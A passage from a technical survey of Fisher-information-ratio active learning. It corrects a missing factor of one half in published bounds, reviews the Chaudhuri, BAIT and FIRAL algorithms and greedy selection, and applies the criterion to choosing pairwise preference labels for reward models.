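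Some later work on the criterion relies on the error of the estimate instead of the variance theorem. Ash, Goel and colleagues developed BAIT, an algorithm that makes a Fisher-based criterion practical for neural networks. It chooses batches by optimising a bound on the error of maximum likelihood estimation.

### The missing factor of one half

The literature often gives the excess log-loss as FIR/n, without the ½. Zhang and Oles's formula, as Sourati and colleagues report it, lacks the factor of −½. The sign may only reflect which way round the ratio is written, but that does not explain the factor of two.

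Lemma 1 in Chaudhuri and colleagues has the same problem. It bounds the expected excess log-loss from above and below, and both bounds approach FIR/n as the number of labels, n, grows. The lemma therefore implies that n times the excess converges to the FIR. Their conference version contains the same formula.

Linear regression with noise of variance one is a simple test of the lemma. In the simplest case, the estimate θ̂ of a single unknown mean θ0 is the average of n measurements, and its variance is exactly 1/n. The log-loss of a measurement y is ½(y − θ)² plus a constant, so the excess loss is ½(θ̂ − θ0)², which averages exactly 1/(2n). The FIR is 1, so the lemma would give 1/n, twice the actual value. With d features and random sampling from the target, the excess is about d/(2n) in large samples, while the lemma would give d/n.

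Normally distributed noise can be arbitrarily large, which strictly violates one of the lemma's conditions, although Chaudhuri and colleagues use regression with such noise as their first example. If the developer keeps the estimate away from 0 and 1, the single comparison with a probability of 0.9 satisfies all the conditions, and its excess log-loss also approaches 1/(2n).

The discrepancy does not show up in their regression example because a second ½ is missing there. They write the negative log-likelihood as (y − θᵀx)², but for noise of variance one it should be half of that. The Fisher information they give, x xᵀ, is correct for the halved version. The excess squared error is d/n under random sampling, so the example appears to confirm the lemma.

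The factor of ½ seems to have dropped out in the appendix. Chaudhuri and colleagues base their lemma on a theorem from *Competing with the Empirical Risk Minimizer in a Single Pass* (Frostig, Ge and colleagues, 2014), which covers training and testing on the same distribution. That theorem includes the ½ in the constant that governs the excess loss, which is d/2 for a correct model with d parameters. Chaudhuri and colleagues extend the theorem to allow different training and test distributions, and they omit the proof. When the two distributions are the same, the extended version should reduce to the original, but its constant is twice as large.

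Chen and Biros's bounds for logistic regression with several classes provide a further check. The factors multiplying FIR/n in the lower and upper bounds both tend to ½ as the number of labels grows.

The error doesn't affect comparisons between designs or Chaudhuri and colleagues' claim that their algorithm is close to optimal, because their upper and lower bounds are too large by the same factor. But it matters to a developer who uses the formula to set a budget. With an FIR of 10 and a target excess log-loss of 0.01, the correct formula gives about 500 labels and the incorrect one gives about 1,000.

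### What "asymptotic" hides

The theorem takes the variance of the limiting distribution, which can differ from the limit of the variances because of rare, very large errors. If the probability of such errors falls to zero as n grows, they don't affect the limiting distribution, but they can still add any amount to the average squared error at finite n.

Errors of this kind can only raise the average. Convergence in distribution alone therefore guarantees that n times the average squared ratio cannot settle below the FIR, but the limit could still be above it. Proving an upper bound would also require showing that the moments converge, and even then the bound would hold only approximately, for large n.

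For logistic models with bounded features and bounded parameters, the moments do converge, but how quickly depends on details that the FIR does not include. The table shows exact calculations for 20 labels, and close approximations for 200, in the example with a true probability of 0.9. The developer restricts the estimate to a range that excludes 0 and 1, as A7 requires. The theory predicts 1 in both of the last two columns.

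| Labels | Range allowed for the estimate | n × average squared ratio | 2n × expected excess log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 1.88 | 1.29 |
| 20 | 0.001 to 0.999 | 5.75 | 2.37 |
| 200 | either | 1.09 | 1.04 |

With 20 labels, there is a 12% chance that every annotator chooses A. The estimate then goes to the top of its range, and the model gives B a probability of 0.01 or 0.001, depending on the range, when the true probability is 0.1. In the first row, this outcome accounts for about 70% of the average squared ratio. Widening the range doesn't make the outcome more likely, but it makes the resulting error much larger. The FIR is 1 in every case.

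The excess log-loss is closer to its predicted value in each row because in such cases it grows in proportion to the logarithm of the error, not the logarithm squared. Such cases still affect it, however. Frostig and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they proved bounds for a finite number of examples. Their lower bound on the excess loss holds whether or not the parameter is bounded. For the upper bound in ordinary least-squares regression, they saw no way to avoid confining the estimate to a bounded set, and the bound includes an extra term for the very unlikely samples in which the estimate is far from the truth.

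## Selecting queries with finite data

To minimise the FIR, a developer needs to know the true parameter θ0, which the labels are collected to estimate. In logistic regression, both information matrices contain the factor π(1 − π), and π depends on θ0.

Suppose that a single parameter θ measures how much people value detail. In some comparisons the responses differ by one unit of detail, and in others by four. A label on a comparison with difference x carries π(1 − π)x² units of information, where π = 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). If people care only a little about detail (θ = 0.2), a label carries 3.4 units on a four-unit comparison and 0.25 on a one-unit comparison. If they care a lot (θ = 2), almost everyone picks the more detailed response in a four-unit comparison, so a label carries only 0.005 units, compared with 0.10 on a one-unit comparison. The developer should therefore query four-unit comparisons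 when θ = 0.2 and one-unit comparisons when θ = 2.

This problem does not arise in linear regression. For other models, statisticians usually substitute a guess for the unknown parameters. *Sampling-Based Batch Sequential Design by Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2026) describes how Fisher-information designs compute the information at a point estimate fitted to the data so far, then choose the next batch. Bayesian designs instead average over the parameter values that remain plausible, which protects against a bad early guess but usually takes more computation.

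### Spending some labels on a rough estimate

Chaudhuri and colleagues get around the circularity by spending some of the labels on a rough estimate. They treat the pool as the target, so I_p is the average information over the pool. Their algorithm has six steps:

1. Draw m₁ examples from the pool uniformly at random and have people label them.
2. Fit the model to these labels by maximum likelihood. Call the estimate θ₁.
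3. Compute the information in every example as if θ₁ were true. Give each example a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to m₂, so as to minimise tr(S⁻¹ I_p), where S is the weighted sum of the examples' information matrices.
4. Divide the weights by m₂ to get a query distribution. Mix it with the uniform distribution over the pool, which gets a share of m₂^(−1/6).
5. Draw m₂ examples from the mixture, allowing repeats, and have people label them.
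6. Fit the model again, using only the second batch.

Step 3 allows fractional weights, which makes it a convex problem, so any local minimum is also the global one. It would be much harder if every weight had to be 0 or 1. Chaudhuri and colleagues rewrite it as a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which certain matrices must have no negative eigenvalues. They split I_p into its eigenvectors v_j, with eigenvalues σ_j, so that the objective becomes Σ σ_j v_jᵀS⁻¹v_j. They then replace each v_jᵀS⁻¹v_j with a new variable c_j that must be at least as large. This condition holds exactly when the matrix with c_j and v_jᵀ in its top row, and v_j and S below them, has no negative eigenvalues. This removes the inverse, so standard software can solve the problem.

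It is still slow. Sourati and colleagues estimate that the running time grows with the square of the pool's size, which is 1.6 quadrillion for a pool of 40 million pairs like Skywork's.

The mixing in step 4 protects against a bad first estimate. If θ₁ leads the algorithm to undersample a direction that matters for the target, the random queries still provide some information about it. The random share is large, at 32% when m₂ is 1,000 and 10% when m₂ is a million, but the loss can be small. In the earlier example of everyday and code questions, mixing the best split with 32% random queries lowers the share of code from 25% to 20% and raises the FIR only from 1.60 to 1.62.

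### How much the guarantee promises

The main theorem of Chaudhuri and colleagues gives an upper bound for this algorithm:

expected excess log-loss ≤ (1 + 2/(β − 1))⁴ · (1 + ε) · FIR_min/m₂ + R/m₂²

FIR_min is the smallest ratio that any query distribution can reach, R is an upper bound on the log-loss, and ε shrinks roughly in proportion to m₂^(−1/6). β, which must be at least 10, sets how accurate the first estimate must be. For every example in the pool, the information computed at θ₁ must be within a fraction 1/β of the true information.

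They also prove a lower bound for maximum likelihood with any fixed query distribution q:

expected excess log-loss ≥ (1 − ε′) · FIR_q/m₂ − L²/(c m₂²)

Here L limits the size of the scores, and the queries carry at least a fraction c of the target's information in every direction. A smaller c makes the correction terms larger, so a design that collects almost no information in some direction needs very many labels to reach its predicted accuracy. Both bounds omit the factor of ½ discussed earlier.

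If β also grows with the sample, the two bounds match to leading order. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that one extra round of querying is enough, and that further rounds could improve only the smaller terms.

The theorem assumes that the labels follow the model and that the log-loss is convex, with bounded values and scores. I_p must be invertible, and the information in an example must change smoothly with the parameter and not depend on the label. Logistic regression with bounded features and parameters meets these conditions if the model is correct and the features vary in every direction. The upper bound holds with probability 1 − δ, because the first batch might be unrepresentative. The size of the first batch must exceed four quantities, one of which is proportional to β²/δ.

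A developer therefore pays for a better constant with a larger first batch:

| β | Published constant, (1 + 2/(β − 1))⁴ | With a square instead | β² relative to β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.23 | 1.49 | 1 |
| 18 | 1.56 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 36 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 13 |
| 84 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 71 |

The proof doesn't need a fourth power. It replaces θ₁ with θ₀ twice, once for the chosen design and once for the best design. Each time, one matrix contributes a factor of at most (β + 1)/β and the other at most β/(β − 1), so their product is at most (β + 1)/(β − 1), or 1 + 2/(β − 1). Chaudhuri and colleagues square this bound at each replacement, which gives the fourth power. Sourati and colleagues start from the same inequalities and get the unsquared bound for a single replacement, so two replacements should give a square.

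Even the smaller constant is too large to guarantee the saving in the two-type example. The best split there needs 20% fewer labels than random sampling, because its FIR is 1.6 instead of 2. At β = 10, the guarantee allows an effective FIR as high as 3.57 with the published constant and 2.39 with the corrected one, both worse than random sampling's 2. In practice the algorithm would do better, since the information per label cancels in this example and an error in θ₁ would not change the chosen split. The theorem's bound doesn't reflect this because it covers the worst case.

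The proof's allowance for mixing is also cautious. It multiplies the bound by 1/(1 − m₂^(−1/6)), which is 1.46 for 1,000 labels, although the actual increase in the example is 1.4%. This factor alone stays above 1.25, the ratio of 2 to 1.6, until the second batch reaches 15,625 labels.

The labels in the first batch also count toward the total, even though the final fit doesn't use them. If the best split needs 800 labels to match 1,000 random ones, a first batch of more than 200 brings the total above 1,000.

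The guarantee is more useful where active learning could save many labels. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error* (2018) analyses a similar method, which fits a rough classifier to random examples and then queries near its decision boundary. In large samples, its advantage over random sampling is within a small constant factor of one divided by the classifier's final error rate. It could therefore reduce the number of labels needed by a factor on the order of 100 at a 1% error rate, but only about 3 at 30%. Random sampling wastes most of its labels when the classifier is accurate, because the classifier is already confident about most random examples.

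### Cheaper objectives

Many algorithms minimise something simpler than the FIR. Sourati and colleagues describe a chain of approximations that starts by replacing θ0 with the current estimate. They show that the true FIR of a design is at most (β + 1)/(β − 1) times its estimated FIR, or 1.22 times at β = 10, if the current estimate is based on enough labels. The bound gives the least protection in the early rounds, when a developer has few labels and the estimate is poor.

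Next, the developer can drop the target and minimise tr(I_q⁻¹), although this can raise the FIR, as it did in the two-type example.

The last approximation is to maximise tr(I_q) instead. According to Sourati and colleagues, Zhang and Oles selected single queries in this way, and Fukumizu used the same objective to choose a distribution from which to draw queries at random. The two traces satisfy

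tr(I_q⁻¹) ≥ d²/tr(I_q)

because the average of a set of positive numbers is never smaller than their harmonic mean. This inequality is no use to the developer. Raising tr(I_q) lowers the floor under tr(I_q⁻¹), but nothing stops tr(I_q⁻¹) from rising.

In the earlier case, code labels carry slightly more information, so maximising tr(I_q) puts every query on code questions. Suppose a label carries 0.25 units on a code question and 0.2 on an everyday one. Moving from an equal split to code questions alone lowers the floor on tr(I_q⁻¹) from 17.8 to 16, but tr(I_q⁻¹) itself rises from 18 to infinity, and the FIR also becomes infinite. Maximising tr(I_q) therefore gives no guarantee about tr(I_q⁻¹) or the FIR.

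### Greedy selection

An annotation team usually needs a list of specific comparisons, not a set of fractional weights. Chen and Biros point out that finding the batch that minimises the FIR is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case. The usual shortcut is greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the query that most improves the objective, given the queries already in the batch.

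Nemhauser and colleagues proved that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible improvement under two conditions. Adding a query must never make the objective worse, and queries must have diminishing returns, so that a query helps a batch no more than it helps any smaller batch contained in it. Diminishing returns are called submodularity when the objective is maximised and supermodularity when it is minimised. With a prior on the parameters, the D-optimal objective has diminishing returns, but the FIR in general does not.

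For example, suppose that the responses in the target comparisons differ only in how detailed they are. The pool contains mixed comparisons, in which one response is both more detailed and friendlier, and friendliness comparisons, in which only the friendliness differs. The developer starts with a variance of 1 for each parameter and buys labels in blocks of 16, each block carrying about 4 units of information. A friendliness block on its own leaves the variance of the detail parameter at 1. A mixed block lowers it to 0.56, and a friendliness block after the mixed one lowers it by another 0.25, to 0.31, because the developer can now separate the effect of friendliness from that of detail. The returns from the friendliness block therefore increase once the developer has the mixed block.

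In *Approximate Supermodularity Bounds for Experimental Design*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2017) prove a weaker guarantee for trace objectives. Greedy selection achieves at least 1 − e^(−α) of the best possible improvement, where α is 1 for objectives with diminishing returns and smaller for the rest. Their lower bound on α falls as the labels become more informative relative to the prior, and as the target's information becomes more uneven across directions. In the friendliness example, the target has no information about one parameter, so the bound on α is zero and the guaranteed improvement is zero too.

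Their bound can also be far too pessimistic. In the example of everyday and code questions, with a prior variance of 1, 100 queries and 0.25 units of information per label, it guarantees only about 1.5% of the best possible improvement. Yet greedy selection is optimal here, because each type has its own parameter and each further label on a type helps less than the one before. *Batch greedy maximization of non-submodular functions* (2020) reports a similar gap for a related problem, where some worst-case bounds were trivial even though the greedy algorithm performed impressively.

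Even a batch that achieves the full 63% can be far from the best, because the percentage measures improvement over having no queries. Without labels the FIR is infinite, so developers add a small number such as 0.001 to each diagonal entry of the summed information matrix. In the two-type example, the objective then starts at 250, and 800 well-chosen labels would lower it to 0.002. A batch that achieved 63% of this improvement could leave it at 92, or 46,000 times the best value. Starting from existing labels reduces the problem but does not remove it.

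Sourati and colleagues take an approach that Hoi and colleagues developed for logistic regression and extend it to any model that predicts labels from examples. They replace the FIR with an approximation that, unlike the FIR, has diminishing returns. The 63% guarantee applies to this approximation, and they do not bound its difference from the FIR. The approximation becomes more accurate as δ, the number added to the diagonal, gets smaller, but its starting value is proportional to −1/δ, so achieving 63% of the improvement from that value becomes a weaker guarantee.

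### When the information matrix has no inverse

Each label in logistic regression provides information in only one direction, so a model with d parameters needs labels in at least d different directions before I_q has an inverse. If a neural network has a billion parameters and the developer buys 100,000 labels, the labels provide no information in at least 999.9 million directions. If the target depends on any of those directions, the FIR is infinite for every possible batch.

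Adding a constant δ to each diagonal entry of I_q, known as regularisation, makes the matrix invertible but also changes which queries the criterion favours. In the two-type example, if each label carries 0.25 units of information, the best share of code queries falls from 0.25 to 0.25 − 2δ. With δ = 0.001 the difference is negligible. With δ = 0.1 the best share is 5%, half of what random sampling would give, and from δ = 0.125 upwards the criterion selects no code queries at all. Regularisation also makes the criterion depend on the units of the parameters, whereas the unregularised FIR does not.

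A large δ can be reasonable when it represents real prior knowledge. *Gone Fishing* (Ash, Goel and colleagues, 2021) shows that in linear regression with a normal prior on the parameters, the regularised trace is proportional to the expected squared prediction error for any number of labels. The prior adds a fixed amount to the summed information, so its share per label shrinks as labels accumulate. In the two-type example, a prior variance of 1 corresponds to δ = 0.1 after ten labels and 0.001 after a thousand. Spending the first ten labels almost entirely on everyday questions makes sense if the developer already has a fair idea of both parameters. If δ is there only to keep the software from failing, its value is arbitrary and can still change the design.

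The problem is worst when an algorithm scores each candidate on its own, as Sourati and colleagues say Settles and Craven's does. In logistic regression, the matrix to invert is then δ times the identity plus a single term, π(1 − π)x xᵀ. As δ shrinks, the factor π(1 − π) cancels and the ranking comes to depend only on xᵀI_p x divided by the squared length of x. The score then no longer depends on how uncertain the label is. It favours examples that point in the direction where the target has the most information, so a batch of the top scorers may all point the same way.

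Developers can also reduce the number of parameters by treating everything below the network's last layer as fixed and calculating the information only for the last layer's weights. If the lower layers are fixed, the model is a logistic regression and the earlier theory applies, provided that the labels follow that model. If the developer retrains the whole network after each batch, the calculation leaves out uncertainty in the lower layers. Two kinds of question may produce identical inputs to the last layer because the network has not yet learned to tell them apart, and the criterion will then assign little value to labelling both.

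### BAIT

Ash and colleagues combined these methods in BAIT (Batch Active learning via Information maTrices). The algorithm starts with about 100 random labels and fits the network. It then computes last-layer information matrices for the pool and regularises the matrix for the labelled examples. To choose a batch of B queries, it greedily adds 2B examples, each time picking the one that minimises the regularised trace, and then removes the B examples whose removal increases the trace least. After annotators label the batch, BAIT retrains the network and recomputes the matrices, because the features have changed.

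Ash and colleagues add the removal step because the trace lacks diminishing returns. Removing examples sometimes improved performance, but adding more than 2B examples before removing any brought no further gain. The Woodbury identity lets BAIT update the inverse after each addition without recomputing it from scratch.

The published algorithm starts each batch from the average information of the labelled examples but adds the full information of each new query. A thousand old labels therefore count for about as much as one new one, and the algorithm may choose queries in directions that are already well estimated from earlier labels.

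The experiments used three image datasets (MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10) and one tabular dataset, with batches of 10, 100 and 1,000 queries and five repetitions. BAIT matched or beat the best of four alternatives, which included random sampling and BADGE, the leading method at the time. Ash and colleagues found random sampling "surprisingly effective" in regression tasks, though BAIT did at least as well.

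One test of BAIT removed the target matrix, I_p, from its objective. The test used MNIST images projected onto 128 random directions, so that the directions with the most variation were not necessarily the most useful for telling digits apart. BAIT clearly outperformed the other methods, but without I_p it did no better than they did. On features that a network had already learned, the differences were small. I_p therefore seems to matter most when the features are poor.

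A simulation with 100 parameters shows why. Some parameters affected predictions much more often than others. The method that maximised the determinant went through the parameters in turn, regardless of how often each one mattered. BAIT concentrated on those that mattered often and had a lower error.

These results are evidence that the objective works in practice, but they do not extend the theorem to neural networks. Ash and colleagues state that the classical conditions do not hold for them.

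### FIRAL

Chen and Biros developed FIRAL (Fisher Information Ratio Active Learning) to get a guarantee for the queries an algorithm actually selects. It applies to logistic regression with two or more classes. With enough labels, their bounds on the expected excess log-loss are, up to constants,

lower: (e^(−α) + α − 1)/α² · FIR/n

upper: (e^α − α − 1)/α² · FIR/n

This α is unrelated to the one for greedy selection. It shrinks as 1/√n and grows with the number of parameters. The multipliers are 0.37 and 0.72 at α = 1, and 0.48 and 0.52 at α = 0.1, close to the limit of ½. To show that a design with an FIR of 1.6 beats random sampling with an FIR of 2, the design's upper bound must be below random sampling's lower bound. If α is the same for both, it must be below about 0.33, which takes nine times as many labels as reaching α = 1.

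The bounds require the features to be sub-Gaussian under both the query and the target distribution. Roughly, extreme values in every direction must be at least as rare as under a normal curve. Bounded features always meet this condition, so it is weaker than the one in Chaudhuri and colleagues' theorem.

FIRAL first finds the best fractional weights, much as Chaudhuri and colleagues do. It then picks whole examples one at a time so that their combined information comes as close as possible to that of the fractional solution, even in the direction where it falls furthest short. Chen and Biros prove that the resulting ratio is within a factor of 1 + ε of the best achievable, provided that the batch contains at least

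(32D + 16√D)/ε²

queries, where D is the number of parameters and ε is less than 1. Their MNIST experiment used 20 features and ten classes, which makes 180 parameters. Even for ε close to 1, which allows a ratio twice the best, the theorem needs a batch of about 6,000 queries. The experiment used at most 160 labels in total. For a two-choice model with 4,096 features, the minimum is about 132,000, more than all the human labels Skywork collected in nine months.

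The overall guarantee also includes a factor of 2e^(2α₀) because the ratio is computed at an initial estimate. Even if that estimate were perfect and α₀ were zero, the factor would still be two, so the theorem can't confirm a saving of 20%.

The experiments are more encouraging than these figures. Chen and Biros varied the spread of the queries on artificial data that followed the model, with 1,600 or 3,200 labels, and the excess log-loss rose almost in proportion to the FIR. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and 50 classes of ImageNet, FIRAL was consistently more accurate than five alternatives, including BAIT, though its lead over random sampling on ImageNet was marginal in the later rounds.

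BAIT's first batch of 50 ImageNet pictures covered 21 of the 50 classes, while FIRAL's covered 37. Fifty random pictures would cover about 32 if the classes were equally common. Chen and Biros suggest that the lack of variety in BAIT's batch could explain its poor results with few labels. Both algorithms minimise the same objective, so how they do it can matter as much as the objective.

The original FIRAL could handle only a few thousand examples and up to 50 classes. *A Scalable Algorithm for Active Learning* (Chen, Wen and Biros, 2024) made it fast enough for 1.3 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes, with no noticeable loss of accuracy in its tests. The faster version saves time partly by ignoring the information that links the parameters of different classes. This shortcut would discard no information in a model of two-way choices, which has only one set of parameters.

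### Recent uses

Researchers still use these methods, often in altered forms. *Active Learning for Continual Learning* (2025) applies Fisher information to models that learn a series of tasks, and starts from the same log-likelihood ratio and the same assumption of a true parameter. *ActivePusher* (2025) uses a modified BAIT to choose which pushing actions a robot should try. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) uses BAIT as a baseline, with last-layer Fisher information and a regularisation of 0.001.

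Some newer scores resemble the FIR but measure something else. *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) selects tasks for tuning how several language models communicate. It scores each task by tr(B⁻¹F), where F is the task's information matrix and B starts as the average information matrix over a representative pool. This score inverts the baseline B, whereas the FIR inverts the information after the new query. To first order, adding F to B increases the logarithm of B's determinant by tr(B⁻¹F), so the score is closer to D-optimality than to the FIR.

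### Choosing queries from earlier labels

Using early labels to choose later queries breaks the variance theorem's assumption of independent draws, because the composition of the final dataset then depends on how the first annotators answered. A list of queries fixed in advance would do little harm, since the labels would still be independent of one another.

This can bias an estimate even when every annotator follows the model. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer A in some comparison and the developer can collect two labels. If the first annotator chooses A, the developer considers the comparison settled and uses the second label elsewhere. If the first chooses B, the developer asks a second annotator about the same comparison. The estimated share for A is then 1 with probability 0.6, one half with probability 0.24 and 0 with probability 0.16. Its average is 0.72, although the true share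 is 0.6.

Chaudhuri and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting the final model to the second batch alone. Once the first batch has fixed the query distribution, the second batch consists of independent draws from that distribution. The drawback is that the final fit doesn't use the m₁ labels from the first batch.

BAIT and FIRAL keep all the labels from every round, which is the natural choice when labels are expensive. With many labels, this may do little harm, because the score of each new label still averages zero at the true parameter, given the earlier data. If the mix of queries also stabilizes, the usual normal approximation can hold even though the labels are not independent. With few labels, the bias can matter, and the FIR does not include it.

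## The criterion applied to pairwise preferences

Applying the Fisher information ratio to human preferences requires a model of how people choose between two responses. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward that is linear in a set of features. Fitting this model is a logistic regression, so the results of the previous sections apply unchanged as long as people choose the way the model assumes.

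### The information in one comparison

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B on prompt x as

P(A preferred) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

Here r is the reward, and the margin m is the difference in reward between responses A and B. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of numbers describing prompt x and response y. The margin is then θᵀz, where z = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B) is the feature difference.

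Code the label y as 1 if the annotator prefers A and 0 otherwise. The slope of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so the score works out as (y − σ(θᵀz)) z. Only y is random, and its variance is σ(1 − σ). The Fisher information in one comparison is therefore

I(z) = σ(θᵀz) (1 − σ(θᵀz)) z zᵀ

This is the earlier logistic-regression formula with a feature difference in place of the features. The factor in front, the weight, depends only on the margin:

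| Margin | Share of annotators who prefer A | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) derive from the formula that the responses should differ a lot in their features and that the outcome should be hard to predict. They compare an obvious choice to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which we would learn little about either player.

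The two requirements often conflict, because a larger feature difference usually means a larger margin. If all pairs differ in a single feature, the information is proportional to m²σ(m)(1 − σ(m)). This is zero for a tie and peaks at a margin of 2.4, where 92% of annotators make the same choice. A tie between two nearly identical responses provides almost no information, even though it has the largest possible weight.

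The most informative ties are between responses with large differences that cancel out. Suppose people value detail and friendliness equally, with θ = (1, 1), and A is three units more detailed while B is three units friendlier. The margin is zero and z = (3, −3), so the label carries a lot of information about how people trade detail off against friendliness. A pair with z = (0.1, −0.1) is also a tie, but its label carries only 1/900 as much information.

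But labels on tied pairs give no information about the overall size of the weights. If people cared twice as much about both qualities, A and B would still tie. The size determines how consistently people pick the better response, for instance whether 73% or 88% of them do, so estimating it requires pairs with a clear winner. If a developer took uncertainty sampling to its limit and queried only exact ties, I_q would have no inverse, and the FIR would be infinite for any target that included clear winners. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a related problem. Its model multiplies the difference in reward by a factor for how closely annotators attend to the reward, and labels on a single comparison are not enough to separate the two.

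### The ratio for a reward model

Write w(z) for the weight of a pair at the true parameter θ0. The matrix I_p is the average of w(z) z zᵀ over the target pairs, and I_q is the same average over the queries. Rearranging the trace gives

FIR = E_p[ w(z) · zᵀ I_q⁻¹ z ]

With n labels, zᵀ I_q⁻¹ z / n is approximately the variance of the estimated margin for the pair z. The FIR is therefore an average of these variances over the target, weighted most heavily toward close pairs. An error of 0.5 in the margin moves the predicted probability from 50% to 62% for a tie, but only from 99.3% to 99.6% at a margin of 5.

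The target distribution p is harder to specify here than in text classification. Users supply the prompts, but the language model generates the responses, and the developer has to decide which pairs of responses matter. Best-of-N with 16 responses involves 120 possible pairs for each prompt. Reinforcement learning changes the language model, so the pairs the reward model has to compare late in training may differ from those at the start.

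The query distribution q describes the pairs that annotators see. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) describes the common practice, in which the initial model generates several responses to each prompt and the developer picks two at random. If those pairs also represent the target, then q = p and the FIR equals d, the number of features. The developer uses the current estimate in place of θ0, the set of feature weights that reproduces the annotators' choices.

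### Why only differences in reward can be learned

If the reward of every response to a prompt rose by the same amount, the margins and the annotators' predicted choices would stay the same. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore reveal only differences in reward. Features that describe the prompt alone, such as its topic or length, cancel out of z. A reward model might score an excellent answer to one question at 3 and an equally good answer to another at −1, and no amount of same-prompt data would correct this.

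This cancellation does no harm when the target contains only same-prompt pairs, because the cancelled directions contribute nothing to either information matrix and the developer can drop them before inverting I_q. The cancellation matters if the developer wants to compare scores across prompts, for example to find the worst responses in a day's traffic. The target then includes pairs from different prompts, and the FIR is infinite unless some queries also pair responses to different prompts. Shen and colleagues allow annotators to make such comparisons, which leaves only one overall constant undetermined.

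### What a linear reward head buys

The features usually come from a language model with its final layer removed. Liu and colleagues report 768 features for the small version of GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. A developer who freezes the language model and fits only the weights θ is training a linear reward head.

Freezing gives the log-likelihood the single peak that the variance theorem needs. It also lets the developer compute each feature difference only once, and it reduces the information matrix for LLaMA 7B from about seven billion rows to 4,096. The guarantees of Chaudhuri and colleagues and of Chen and Biros also apply, subject to their conditions on the features and the number of labels. With random queries from the target, the FIR is 4,096, so Skywork's 100,000 human labels would give an expected excess log-loss of about 0.02 if the Bradley–Terry model were correct.

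The drawback is that some weighted sum of the frozen features has to reproduce people's choices, and the language model learned those features mainly to predict text. Suppose one response cites a real court case, the other cites an invented one, and the features of the two responses barely differ. Then z is close to zero and the criterion gives the pair almost no value, even though labels on such pairs could teach a trainable network to tell real cases from invented ones.

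Liu and colleagues note that developers usually train the whole reward model, not just its head. As a compromise, Shen and colleagues freeze the language model, put a small network with three hidden layers on top of it, and compute the Fisher information only for that network's last layer. After each batch they retrain the whole small network. They conjecture that this works because language-model features are already nearly linear in the reward, and they leave open whether features that capture human values differ from those that are best for generating text.

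### What the selection methods optimise

None of the main methods for choosing preference data minimises the FIR. They use three other scores, which can favour different queries from the same pool.

In the earlier example, everyday and code questions each have their own parameter, and here both parameters equal 1. Code makes up a tenth of the target, and every target pair differs by one unit, so its margin is 1. The developer already has 60 everyday labels and 40 code labels on such pairs and can buy one more. The candidates are an everyday pair and a code pair that each differ by one unit, and a code pair that differs by five units, on which 99.3% of annotators would agree.

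| Score (higher is better) | Everyday, 1 unit | Code, 1 unit | Code, 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the estimated margin | 0.29 | 0.36 | **1.78** |
| Gain in log-determinant, without the weight | 0.017 | 0.025 | **0.486** |
| Gain in log-determinant, with the weight | 0.017 | **0.025** | 0.021 |
| Fall in expected excess log-loss (millionths) | **123** | 30 | 26 |

The first two scores favour the five-unit code pair because they do not discount a label the developer could have predicted. The weighted determinant favours the one-unit code pair because a D-optimal design would split the labels equally, and code has fewer so far. Minimising the FIR favours the everyday pair because the FIR is lowest with 75% everyday labels and 25% code labels, and code already has 40%.

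#### Determinants without the weight

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha et al., 2024) maximises the determinant of the average of z zᵀ, without the weight σ(1 − σ). The weight depends on the unknown parameter, so the paper replaces it with a constant lower bound, which does not affect the choice of design. The developer can therefore choose every query before collecting any labels. The paper also extends the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem from single feature vectors to lists of them, so that the method can handle rankings of more than two answers.

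Mukherjee and colleagues aim to reduce the largest error on any question in the pool. They mention the average error as an alternative but leave it for future work. For pairs, minimising the expected average squared error would be nearly the same as minimising the FIR with the pool as the target and every pair weighted equally.

Scheid and colleagues use the same kind of design. They also choose all the queries in advance, because it is impractical to wait for annotators to answer each query before choosing the next. They want the finished reward model to pick good responses, but the responses that annotators compare do not need to be good, since comparing two bad responses harms nobody.

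Both groups assume that the feature vectors and θ have length at most 1. The margin then never exceeds 2, so the weight stays between 0.105 and 0.25, and leaving it out changes the information by at most a factor of 2.4. The assumption also implies that at most 88% of annotators prefer the same response in any pair, which is hard to believe when one response gets an arithmetic problem right and the other gets it wrong.

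Without that restriction, the loss can be much larger. In the earlier example of people who care strongly about detail (θ = 2), a label carried 0.005 units of information on a four-unit comparison and 0.10 on a one-unit comparison. An unweighted design would choose the four-unit comparisons and need about 20 times as many labels as a design that chose one-unit comparisons. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) keeps the weight for this reason, in a D-optimal design that also chooses the annotators, and notes that unweighted designs are not guaranteed to be optimal.

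*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts D-optimal design to direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the language model's own probabilities define the reward. Each response has a log-ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model, and the margin is a constant times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. Kveton and colleagues linearize the DPO objective at the network's last layer, which again gives a design problem in feature differences. The same method can select new pairs for annotation or a subset of pairs that already have labels.

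#### Determinants with the weight

Shen and colleagues keep the weight and estimate it from the current reward model. They prefer the determinant to A-optimality because it doesn't require inverting the information matrix, and to G-optimality because it doesn't require the developer to specify which comparisons the model should predict well. This is also the main difference between the determinant and the FIR, which depends on that choice.

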